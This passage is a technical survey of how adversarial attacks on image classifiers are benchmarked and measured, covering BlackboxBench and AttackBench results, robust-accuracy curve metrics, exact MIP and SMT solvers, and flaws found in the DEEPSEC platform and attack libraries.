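Zheng and colleagues compared these attacks with many others in BlackboxBench, which covers 29 attacks that query the target and 30 that work on a substitute model. Most of its 14,950 evaluations test the substitute-model attacks, while 988 test score-based attacks and 630 test decision-based attacks.

The query-based tests use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. The perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10 are 0.03 under ℓ∞ and 1 under ℓ2. Untargeted attacks can make up to 10,000 queries per image and targeted attacks up to 100,000, because most targeted attacks failed completely with the lower limit. Zheng and colleagues mostly used the settings that each attack's inventors recommended.

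The table gives BlackboxBench leaderboard results for ResNet-50, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The leaderboard's tables are unlabeled, but their order and the attacks they include suggest that these are untargeted ℓ∞ results. PPBA is a random search over smooth patterns. PRGF, BASES, MCG and CISA also use surrogate models, substitutes that the attacker can examine freely. RayS looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest, and Sign Flip reverses random parts of the perturbation while shrinking it.

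| Attack | Output used | Surrogate | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | No | 99.8% | 395 | 190 |
| Square Attack | Scores | No | 98.6% | 79 | 26 |
| PPBA | Scores | No | 99.1% | 65 | 16 |
| PRGF | Scores | Yes | 100% | 244 | 1 |
| BASES | Scores | Yes | 100% | 299 | 38 |
| MCG | Scores | Yes | 100% | 38 | 1 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | No | 91% | 1,906 | 1,025 |
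| RayS | Labels | No | 100% | 512 | 339 |
| Sign Flip | Labels | No | 100% | 203 | 120 |
| CISA | Labels | Yes | 100% | 1,033 | 467 |

Zheng and colleagues name MCG as the best score-based attack and CISA as the best decision-based one, based mainly on their ImageNet results. The CIFAR-10 results also favor MCG. CISA leads under ℓ2, averaging 256 queries compared with 2,692 for HopSkipJump, and Boundary Attack got within the budget on only 5% of images. But in the untargeted ℓ∞ test above, Sign Flip needed about a fifth as many queries as CISA. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both norms, including some designed for only one, which may explain part of the difference.

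The average query counts include only successful attacks, so an attack that succeeds only on easy images can look efficient. Against one adversarially trained model, the ZO-signSGD attack averaged 635 queries but fooled the model on only 16% of images, while Square Attack averaged 1,085 queries and fooled it on 53%.

The success rates on that model are doubtful. RayS reached 79% using only labels, while most of the score-based attacks stayed below 60%. A score-based attacker can always ignore the scores and run RayS, so having more information should not be a disadvantage. Zheng and colleagues also list the model's accuracy on unaltered images as only 60.75%, compared with 89.69% for another adversarially trained model with the same architecture. The lower figure looks more like accuracy under a strong attack. If it is, success rates of 79% for RayS and 96% for MCG are hard to believe.

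### How much a surrogate helps

MCG uses surrogate models to train a network that generates perturbations, and adapts the network to the target as it receives the target's outputs. It then passes the result to an ordinary search. Its median query count was one, so its first image fooled the target at least half the time. In those cases, the attacker had already found the perturbation without the target, and the query only confirmed that it worked.

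A targeted ℓ∞ test on ResNet-50 separates the surrogate's contribution from that of the search. Square Attack alone averaged 605 queries, and MCG followed by Square Attack averaged 158. Both succeeded on every image, and running MCG first cut the average number of queries by almost three quarters.

CISA uses its surrogate to find a misclassified image fairly close to the original. It then removes as much of the perturbation as it can, using the surrogate's gradients and the labels from earlier queries to guide its sampling.

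PRGF and BASES averaged more queries than Square Attack and PPBA in the table, even though they had surrogates. PRGF usually succeeded at once but needed a great many queries when it did not. Zheng and colleagues still conclude that combining queries with a surrogate is the most promising approach, but the surrogate's advantage may shrink at very small perturbation budgets. On ImageNet with ε = 1/255, they report a 31% success rate for both MCG and Square Attack, although they say that MCG was better at every budget.

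The query counts also leave out the work of obtaining a surrogate, and an outsider may not have one that resembles the target. *TransferBench*, a benchmark presented in 2025, argues that researchers had tested attacks based on groups of surrogates only under overly optimistic conditions, without considering how the choice of surrogates affects the results, how the attacks perform on robust targets, or whether querying the target is necessary.

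BlackboxBench covers attacks published up to 2023, so MCG and CISA lead only among those. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (2026) gives the average running time of DACES, a newer decision-based attack, as 25 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 75 for CGBA and 126 for Triangle Attack, which came second to CISA in the ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, DACES and CGBA were almost equal, at 23.6 and 23.8 seconds. These times don't show whether DACES needs fewer queries than CISA, which is not in the comparison.

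### Seven general-purpose optimisers

BlackboxBench tests methods designed for attacking classifiers, but Zarzecki and Arabas tested seven general-purpose optimisers in August 2026: a genetic algorithm, differential evolution, three self-adjusting versions of it (JADE, SADE and SHADE), the Grey Wolf Optimizer and INFO. Each had access to the model's probabilities and could change every value in the image by up to ε. The optimisers maximised the cross-entropy minus α times a penalty on the perturbation's size. Each run had 500 candidates per generation and up to 500 generations, so it made at most about 250,000 queries.

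The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images on which each optimiser succeeded.

| Optimiser | ε = 0.01, α = 0.1 | ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 | ε = 0.2, α = 0.1 | ε = 0.2, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 2.6% | 61.0% | 97.4% | 57.1% |
| SHADE | 2.6% | 40.3% | 89.6% | 55.8% |
| JADE | 2.6% | 50.6% | 81.8% | 54.5% |
| Differential evolution | 3.9% | 59.7% | 74.0% | 59.7% |
| SADE | 1.3% | 37.7% | 66.2% | 55.8% |
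| Grey Wolf Optimizer | 0% | 32.5% | 62.3% | 10.4% |
| INFO | 1.3% | 26.0% | 53.2% | 53.2% |

The percentages imply that there were only 77 images, so each image accounts for 1.3 percentage points. The ImageNet results imply 20 images. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, five of the seven optimisers succeeded on all 20, SHADE on 19 and INFO on 17. None of the seven succeeded on any image with ε = 0.01.

The optimisers may have contributed little to the successes with α = 0. Zarzecki and Arabas report the average number of "queries" before the first success, and with α = 0 it is almost always 1. Since the first generation alone has 500 candidates, they are probably counting generations. The successful images seem to have come from the random first population, so the last column mostly shows how often a few hundred random perturbations include one that works. INFO did no better at this budget with the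 penalty. The genetic algorithm did improve, from 57.1% to 97.4%, and took an average of 4.2 generations, or about 2,100 queries.

Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that a moderate penalty helps by drawing the candidates towards smaller perturbations that still cross the boundary. But a penalty on size should, if anything, make it harder to change the label. Hundreds of further generations without the penalty also added almost no successes, which is odd, so those runs may not have worked as intended. The penalty also differs from the published formula. The formula squares the ℓ2 norm, but the reported objective values fit the norm without the square.

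The budgets make the results look better than they are. An ε of 0.2 is more than six times the usual 8/255, and an ε of 0.01 is about a third of it. Square Attack succeeded on 98.6% of images in BlackboxBench with ε = 0.03 and an average of 79 queries. The gap is large, even though the models were different. The general-purpose optimisers start from independent random changes to thousands of values, and the effects of these changes mostly cancel. Square Attack changes neighbouring values together, which suits images much better.

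Zarzecki and Arabas also argue that the attacker's problem has many local optima, because a simple search found different perturbations with different random seeds. The search raises random values until the label changes, then reduces each change as far as it can without restoring the correct label. However, it would also find different perturbations on the toy classifier, which has only one closest adversarial image. Starting from the "cat" image (0.3, 0.3), the search could reach the boundary by raising the first pixel by 0.233 or the second by 0.175. It could not reduce either change any further, although the smallest perturbation under ℓ2 changes both pixels. A neural network probably does have many local optima, but this experiment doesn't prove it.

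### More queries, but no gradients

Even a good search usually needs more queries than a white-box attack. Ten steps of PGD take 20 queries, while Square Attack averaged 79 and NES 395 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model. Targeted attacks need still more. A company that monitors its service might notice hundreds of nearly identical images from one customer.

An attacker who uses only the model's outputs doesn't need usable gradients. *Square Attack* notes that its method is unaffected by gradient masking, where a model's gradients give an attacker little useful information. The method's acceptance rule only compares two margins, and rescaling the logits doesn't change which one is lower.

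The attacker needs reliable outputs. One defence on the BlackboxBench leaderboard adds random noise to every input. Against it, Square Attack's average rose to 735 queries and its success rate fell to 81.2%. The noise can give a bad square a misleadingly good score, so that the attack accepts it and then rejects better squares that score worse. NES is less sensitive to such errors because it averages over many outputs. Its success rate fell only from 99.8% to 94.2%, though it needed about twice as many queries as it did without the defence.

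## Measuring attacks on equal terms

Suppose two attacks run on the same three images, all of which the model classifies correctly beforehand. Attack A finds adversarial examples at ℓ∞ distances of 1, 3 and 4, in units of 1/255. Attack B finds them at 2, 2 and 5. Which attack is better depends on the measure, since A has the lower mean distance and B has the lower median.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Better attack |
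|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at ε = 1 | 33% | 0% | A |
| Success rate at ε = 2 | 33% | 67% | B |
| Success rate at ε = 3 | 67% | 67% | Neither |
| Success rate at ε = 4 | 100% | 67% | A |
| Median distance | 3 | 2 | B |
| Mean distance | 2.67 | 3 | A |

A success rate at one budget counts a near miss as a complete failure. The median ignores how large the largest distances are, so B's median would still be 2 if its third distance were 500. The mean accounts for their size, but a single failure makes it infinite.

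The ranking of real attacks can also change as the distance grows. In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) plotted success rate against ℓ2 distance for the basic iterative method and a version with momentum. On CIFAR-10, the version with momentum led until both attacks succeeded on nearly every image, and then fell behind. Two papers could therefore correctly report different winners if they tested different budgets.

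A strict threshold, such as the 1% accuracy that Sheatsley and colleagues used to rank attacks on MNIST, can also mislead. Under ℓ2, DeepFool and FAB cut accuracy sharply at tiny budgets but never got it below 1%, so they ranked as if they needed an infinite budget. Sheatsley and colleagues found this result puzzling and argue for measures that use the whole range of budgets.

### The area under the curve

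Let ρₐ(ε) be the robust accuracy under attack a at budget ε. At ε = 0 it equals the clean accuracy ρ, which is the accuracy on unaltered images. With N images, it then falls by 1/N each time ε reaches the distance that the attack found for one of them. The area under this curve, up to some limit ε₀, is

∫₀^ε₀ ρₐ(ε) dε.

A stronger attack has a smaller area. The area equals the average distance if distances above ε₀ count as ε₀ and images that the model gets wrong without an attack count as zero. With ε₀ = 4, attacks A and B have the same area, since (1 + 3 + 4) / 3 and (2 + 2 + 4) / 3 are both 2.67. With ε₀ = 5, A's area stays at 2.67 and B's rises to 3.

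Wu and colleagues also recommend an area, but they plot success rates, so a larger area is better. They divide the range of budgets into parts, take the best result in each part and usually fit a fifth-degree polynomial through the points. This is an odd choice, because the polynomial can fall as the budget grows, which a success rate cannot do. The polynomial also has six coefficients, so the five points in one of their examples are too few to determine it. They also offer the option of joining the points with straight lines, which seems safer.

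### AttackBench's rules

Cinà and colleagues base their benchmark, AttackBench, on the area under the robust-accuracy curve. They also limit each attack to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps with one pass of each kind. A wrapper around the model counts the passes separately for each image, without changing the attack's code. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress.

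The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial image that the attack tries, even if the attack returns a different one. This corrects for implementations that return only their last image. It can also help fixed-budget attacks, which may cross the decision boundary well before they reach the edge of their budget.

AttackBench runs a fixed-budget attack ten times on each image to search for the smallest budget that works. The first budget is 100 changed values under ℓ0, 10 under ℓ1, 1 under ℓ2 and 1/255 under ℓ∞. The search doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until one budget has failed and another has worked. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that worked.

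For example, suppose the true distance is 5.3/255 and the attack succeeds whenever success is possible. In units of 1/255, the search tries 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the attack first succeeds at 8. The search then tries 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125. The attack succeeds at the last budget, which is within 0.3% of the true distance.

The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each has only about 100 gradient steps, while a minimum-norm attack can use all 1,000 in one run. If a short run misses an adversarial example that exists, the search rules out that perturbation budget and every smaller one. Fixed-budget attacks are therefore at a disadvantage because the distance isn't known in advance, which seems fair when the task is to find that distance.

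The Carlini–Wagner attack's usual search over c can take far more than the limit of 2,000 passes, so Cinà and colleagues shortened it. With nine values of c, the limit would leave about 110 steps for each. They kept the default settings for all the other attacks. Wu and colleagues instead use the best settings they found at each distance, assuming that a real attacker would tune the attack beforehand. Default settings are closer to what an ordinary user would get, but they can make a good algorithm look bad if they suit a different model.

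Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models, using all 10,000 test images, and a smaller selection of them on four ImageNet models, using 5,000 images. All the attacks were untargeted. They report 815 experiments in total, but their figures for the two datasets add up to 650. The benchmark saves each distance with a digital fingerprint of the image, so other researchers can add a new attack on the same images without rerunning the old ones.

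### The optimality score

AttackBench compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, a*. For each image, a* has the smallest distance that any tested implementation found. If A and B were the only attacks tested, its distances in the example would be 1, 2 and 4. The limit ε₀ is the smallest budget at which a* breaks every image, which is 4 here. An attack's *optimality score* is

(ρε₀ − area under a's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under a*'s curve).

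An attack that never succeeds within the limit has an area of ρε₀. It therefore scores 0, and an attack that matches a* on every image scores 1.

In the example, ρ is 1 and a* has an area of (1 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 2.33. Attacks A and B both score (4 − 2.67) / (4 − 2.33) = 0.8, although A exceeds the best distances by a total of 1 and B by a total of 2. Half of B's excess is on the third image, between 4 and 5, and distance above 4 doesn't affect the score. B would also score 0.8 if it failed on the third image. AttackBench separately reports the success rate with no limit on distance, which would reveal such a failure.

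Cinà and colleagues print the formula with ρ(ε₀) in place of the clean accuracy ρ, but their explanation makes clear that they mean clean accuracy. If the formula were taken literally, ρ(ε₀) for the best attack would be zero. Both A and B would then score 2.67 / 2.33 = 1.14, and weaker attacks would get higher scores.

One very robust image can also push all the scores towards 1, because the hardest image sets ε₀. Cinà and colleagues do not discuss this effect. Suppose the example has a fourth image, and both attacks find its closest adversarial example at a distance of 100. ε₀ rises to 100, A's score to 0.997 and B's to 0.993. The attacks did as well as before on the first three images, but the difference between them now looks negligible. A small gap between two attacks' scores on the same model may therefore hide a larger difference on most of the images.

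For the final ranking, Cinà and colleagues average each attack's scores over the models for a dataset. This gives each model equal weight, so an attack can't win just because it suits one model.

### The Pareto Ensemble Attack

Sheatsley and colleagues had used a similar measure two years earlier. At each budget, their Pareto Ensemble Attack (PEA) takes the results of whichever attack gives the lowest accuracy, so its curve is the lower edge of all the attacks' curves on one graph. They rank each attack by the area between its curve and the PEA's. None of their 576 attacks was the best at every budget.

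In the three-image example, the PEA has an area of 2.33, the same as AttackBench's a*. With budgets up to 5, A's gap is 0.33 and B's is 0.67, so this measure does distinguish A from B.

The PEA and a* can differ because the PEA chooses one attack for all the images at a given budget. Suppose one attack finds distances of 1 and 3 for two images, and another finds 3 and 1. Their curves are identical, so the PEA has the same curve and both attacks look perfect. Choosing the best result for each image gives a distance of 1 for both, which shows that each attack did badly on one image. AttackBench's method is therefore better at finding cases where attacks do badly on different images.

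Sheatsley and colleagues also include computing time in the budget:

B = ℓp + θ · T.

An attack's total is ℓp + θT, where ℓp is the size of the perturbation, T is the time needed to compute it, and θ is the weight given to time. The values tried for θ ranged from 0 to 2. Suppose a slow attack has a perturbation size of 0.20 and a time of 0.30, while a fast one has a size of 0.25 and a time of 0.10. The slow attack has the smaller total when θ is below 0.25, and the fast one does when θ is above 0.25.

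This could suit an attacker who must act quickly, but θ has no meaning until someone chooses a unit of time. The result also depends on the hardware and the code. Sheatsley and colleagues reduce this dependence by running every attack in the same framework. In their MNIST tests, counting time barely changed the rankings under ℓ∞ but changed them considerably under ℓ0. AttackBench instead limits the number of passes and reports running time separately, so readers can decide how much speed matters.

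Both yardsticks depend on how strong the tested attacks are. If the true minimum distances in the example were 0.5, 1 and 2, adding a perfect attack to the comparison would lower ε₀ to 2. A's score would then fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and B's from 0.8 to zero, although neither attack had changed. A score of 1 means only that no other tested attack did better, and better adversarial examples may still exist.

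### Why exact answers are hard to compute

For some networks, an exact solver can find the closest adversarial example. Most of this work concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that compute max(x, 0). A ReLU is "on" when it passes a positive number through unchanged and "off" when it outputs zero. If the on/off state of every ReLU were known, the network would be linear and the closest adversarial example would be easy to find. The search is hard because the number of possible on/off patterns doubles with each added ReLU, from 8 patterns for three ReLUs to about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

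In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given budget is NP-complete. Checking a proposed example takes only one forward pass and a distance measurement. They show that finding one can be hard by turning 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into an attack on a network.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Marro and Lombardi give the network one input for each variable. The original image has every input at 0.5, and the budget is 0.5 under ℓ∞, so the attacker can reach any image. An input means "true" if it is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise. ReLUs can compute "and", "or" and "not", so the network can evaluate the formula. It outputs label 0 for the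 original image, and for every other image it outputs label 1 exactly when the formula is satisfied. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

A polynomial-time method that always found adversarial examples would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does. Finding the smallest perturbation is at least as hard, since its size would show whether an adversarial example exists within any given budget. However, this is a worst-case result about networks built to encode formulas. Adversarial examples may be much easier to find for networks trained on photographs, and Marro and Lombardi make no claim about the average case.

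### Two kinds of exact solver

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, a solver based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that none exist. Here the conditions describe the network, the target label and the maximum distance. Each run determines only whether an adversarial example exists within one given distance, so they used binary search to find the minimum. They started from the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and stopped once the uncertainty was below 0.001. From a distance of 0.042, this takes at most six halvings.

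Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, instead write the network as a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a ReLU's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u · a and y ≤ x − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

The second and fourth inequalities force y to equal x when a = 1, and the first and third force y to be zero when a = 0. The variable a therefore switches the ReLU on or off, and the solver searches over the on/off settings of all the ReLUs. It can minimise the distance to an adversarial example directly or check whether one exists within a single budget.

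Many ReLUs need no switch because x cannot change sign within the perturbation budget, so the ReLU is always on or always off. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough limits on x and refine them only when this might remove a switch. One of their MNIST networks had 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 could change state at ε = 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 546 such ReLUs and took 136 seconds. The limits also have to be tight, because replacing l and u with one symmetric limit raised the average time on the first network from 3.5 seconds to well over an hour.

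### How close attacks come to the true minimum

Carlini and colleagues tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on ten MNIST images with nine target labels each. They used a network with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, and a second version of it trained adversarially. Many of the 90 searches for each network and norm ran out of time, especially on the ordinary network, and the table includes only those that finished. The last column averages the percentage gaps in individual cases, so it can be much larger than the gap between the two average distances, especially under ℓ1.

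| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | True minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six cases are too few to say much about ℓ1 attacks on the ordinary network. The cases the solver finished may not be typical under ℓ∞ either. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for these cases and 0.063 for all 90, so the solver mostly finished on images that were easy to attack.

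The averages also hide many cases in which the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Restarting from random points nearby did not help much. A small initial step towards the true minimum did help, but an attacker would not know the direction.

Carlini and colleagues take these results to support Mądry and colleagues' view that first-order attacks are close to the best possible. That seems too strong when errors reached 40% even on a tiny network. The attack was better at comparing models. On the 35 ℓ∞ cases that finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the true minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the attack's distances from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. An attack that overestimates every distance by a similar proportion can still measure relative robustness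 well.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how many vulnerable images PGD misses at a fixed budget. The networks in the table come from training methods that make robustness easier to prove, and each was trained separately. The last column leaves out images the network misclassified without an attack.

| Dataset and ε | ReLUs | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD found |
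|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4,804 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4,804 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4,804 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 4,804 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 107,496 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% to 77.60% | 77% to 82% |

The CIFAR-10 result is a range because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of the images. This network was very large for an exact solver at the time, but it classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly.

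PGD can miss even when it comes close to the best perturbation. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was much more likely to miss when the true distance to the closest adversarial example was close to ε. If that distance is 0.39 and the closest example an attack finds is at 0.41, the attack has overestimated the distance by 5% but fails completely at ε = 0.4.

Combining attacks brings the measured distance closer to the true minimum. Marro and Lombardi ran six attacks under ℓ∞, including PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and Brendel–Bethge, as well as random noise, on about 2,300 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they kept the closest adversarial example and compared its distance with the exact minimum from Tjeng and colleagues' solver. They used 18 small networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters.

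The pool overestimated the true distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the averages were 4.7% and 2.0%, so the extra computation did not help on CIFAR-10. A straight line fitted to the pool's distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances on average, so a simple correction could remove much of the error. The whole experiment with the slower settings and the exact solver took about 45,000 core-hours, while the faster attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer.

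These averages leave out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases that the solver could not solve, and attacks may do worse on those. The networks were also weak, with at most 56% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. An error of a few per cent on a network with 80,000 parameters may not hold for much larger ones, such as the ordinary CIFAR-10 model in AttackBench, a WideResNet-28-10 with about 36 million parameters.

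The sizes of these networks also don't show what exact solvers can handle now. Tjeng and colleagues' solver was already 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, which appeared the same year.

### DEEPSEC and the danger of faulty code

All these comparisons depend on working attack code. *DEEPSEC* (2019), by Ling, Ji and colleagues, presented a benchmark platform with a common interface for 16 attacks and 13 defences. It concluded that combining several defences does not improve overall protection, and that all the defences were "more or less" effective.

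Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, examined four of DEEPSEC's attacks and one of its defences, and found at least one serious flaw in each. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for the fast gradient sign method, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. For JSMA, DEEPSEC reported 76%, compared with 95% for the CleverHans library's implementation. DEEPSEC reported 75.6% for the basic iterative method and 82.4% for PGD, while earlier work had reported 100% for both.

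Carlini ran DEEPSEC's fast gradient sign attack 16 times. Its success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. If another attack varied as much, the difference between single runs of the two would have a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. Many of the differences in DEEPSEC's tables could therefore be due to chance. The attack has no random step of its own, so this much variation suggests that something else in the procedure was unstable.

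DEEPSEC created adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested the same images on the defended ones, although it described the evaluation as white-box. This measures how well the examples transfer, and an attacker with access to the defended model could do much better.

DEEPSEC also kept only the images that had fooled the undefended model, so an attack could fool a defended model fewer times and still have a higher success rate. Against one defence, a one-step attack towards the least likely class succeeded on about 52 of 134 images (39%), and its iterative version succeeded on 163 of 1,000 (16.3%).

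Some of the results should have looked suspicious. One MNIST attack, for example, succeeded less often at a budget of 0.6 than at 0.2. An attacker with the larger budget can always submit the perturbation found with the smaller one, so a correct measure of the attacker's best result cannot fall as the budget grows. Budgets of 0.5 or more also mean little, because they let an attacker turn any picture solid grey.

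Carlini also objects that DEEPSEC averaged each defence's robustness over all the attacks, because an attacker would choose the most effective one. If nine weak attacks leave a model with 90% accuracy and a tenth reduces it to 0%, the average is still 81%. The averages also mixed attacks designed for different norms.

A common interface makes attacks easier to run side by side, but it doesn't correct errors in their implementations. Carlini recommends checking new code against established implementations, which already existed for all four attacks. AttackBench partly does this by testing several implementations of the same attack, and it often finds large differences between them.

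Bugs can also make a defence look strong. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the best attacks succeeded only 11% of the time on CIFAR-10 in the tests published with a defence called Sabre. Correcting one line of the evaluation code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's developers then changed the defence, but the new version had another bug, and correcting one more line left it less robust than the baseline.

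## Which attacks and parts do best

Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to rank complete attacks as implemented in software libraries. The CIFAR-10 ranking covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on one ordinary model and four defended ones. Two of the defences are forms of adversarial training, one has mathematical guarantees of robustness, and one obscures its gradients. The ImageNet ranking uses one ordinary model and three adversarially trained ones.

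The table shows the attacks with the highest optimality scores, averaged over the models. An attack that matched the best known result on every image would score 100%.

| Norm | CIFAR-10: first | CIFAR-10: next | ImageNet: first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | Auto-PGD, 90.9 | Auto-PGD, 98.0 |
| ℓ2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, both 92.9 | Targeted Auto-PGD, 92.2 | DDN, above 98 |
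| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6 | Auto-PGD, 97.5 | Targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2 |

Only ℓ0 has a clear winner, σ-zero, which came first on all five CIFAR-10 models. However, it had little competition. Cinà and colleagues tested six ℓ0 implementations, compared with 42 for ℓ2, but not the Brendel–Bethge attack, which had come closest to σ-zero in earlier tests. An optimality score compares an attack with the best of its competitors, so weaker competitors raise the winner's score.

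The five best ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 are within 2.1 points of each other, and the best one depends on the model. ALMA had the highest ℓ2 score on one adversarially trained model (98.4) and tied for the highest on the ordinary model (98.9). But it scored only 37.6 on the model with obscured gradients, which lowered its average to about 76.

The people who built the benchmark also invented several of the leading attacks, including σ-zero, DDN and FMN. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results much, since Auto-PGD came from another group and did as well as DDN on CIFAR-10.

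### Running times and the weakest attacks

Most of the leading attacks took about 280 seconds on the slowest CIFAR-10 model, apparently for a batch of 128 images. The original version of Auto-PGD took 712 seconds under ℓ∞, more because of its code than its algorithm. The search for the smallest successful budget needs a different ε for each image, and AdvLib is the only library that supports this within a batch. On the ordinary model, AdvLib's version of targeted Auto-PGD took 169 seconds and the original took 626, with almost identical scores. When Cinà and colleagues ran the five best ℓ∞ attacks on one image at a time, all five took between 9 and 12 seconds.

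Some attacks are much faster and only slightly worse. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 98.0 in 1,086 seconds, PDPGD 97.3 in 339 seconds and EAD 90.7 in 78 seconds. VFGA, an ℓ0 attack that stops early, was the fastest of the five best ℓ0 attacks, but its success rate fell from 94.4% on CIFAR-10 to 63.6% on ImageNet.

The fast gradient sign method (62.9), DeepFool (46.8) and Brendel–Bethge (32.0) ranked near the bottom under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. Brendel–Bethge scored low mostly because it failed to find a misclassified image to start from. On the ordinary model under ℓ2, it averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it was still searching for a starting image when it stopped. On an adversarially trained model where it usually found one, it scored 90.7 under ℓ∞.

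The scores of attacks that rarely succeed are also unreliable. On the ordinary model, the TorchAttacks library's version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it can't have attacked anything. Its 5.2% success rate must come from images that the model already misclassified. By AttackBench's definition it should score 0, but its published ℓ2 score is 66.2, higher than the 45.5 for a one-step gradient attack that succeeded on 98.6% of the images.

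One possible cause is that the calculation drew a straight line from the model's clean accuracy down to zero when an attack had no successes to plot. An attack that never succeeded would then score at least 50. The leading attacks succeed on nearly every image, so the problem hardly affects them.

### The same attack in different code

The choice of library often matters more than the choice between two leading attacks. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9 in its original version but only 25.6 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), whose extra random starts used up the allowed queries.

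The gaps on ImageNet are just as large. Under ℓ2, AdvLib's version of Auto-PGD scored 95.9 and the original scored 36.2. Under ℓ∞, the scores were 97.0 and 39.1. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss.

The loss may not be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, the original version scored slightly higher than AdvLib's under ℓ2 (92.9 versus 90.8). It also came first under ℓ1 on ImageNet. If it used cross-entropy there too, something else must have gone wrong under ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

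Other gaps have simpler causes. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack get fewer steps from the same number of queries because they compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. This takes two backward passes, while computing the gradient of the difference takes one.

Cinà and colleagues found that the best implementations usually came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the attack's inventors, while those from ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust rarely did as well. But no library is always a safe choice. The table compares ℓ2 scores for implementations of the same attack on the same model, using two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models.

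| Attack | Model | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | C3 | Foolbox, 95.0 | ART, 0.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | C3 | CleverHans, 95.2 | AdvLib, 81.3 |
| PGD | C5 | TorchAttacks, 94.9 | AdvLib, 29.4 |

The original Brendel–Bethge code crashed unless it found a misclassified starting point for every image in the batch, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashed during projection.

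### New combinations on MNIST

Comparing complete attacks can't show which of their parts make them effective. Sheatsley and colleagues tested all 576 combinations of parts in a single framework, using seven datasets. Three contain images, namely MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes). The other four contain measurements of network traffic, phishing pages or malware, with only 41 to 58 values per example. They ran each attack for 1,000 iterations and took the median of ten trials.

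The researchers measured the budget each attack needed to bring accuracy below 1% on an ordinary MNIST model. For each norm, the table compares the normalised budgets of the best of the eight known attacks and the best new combination.

| Norm | Best known attack | Its budget | Best new combination | Its budget | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | JSMA | 0.17 | Adam with DLR loss | 0.10 | 41% |
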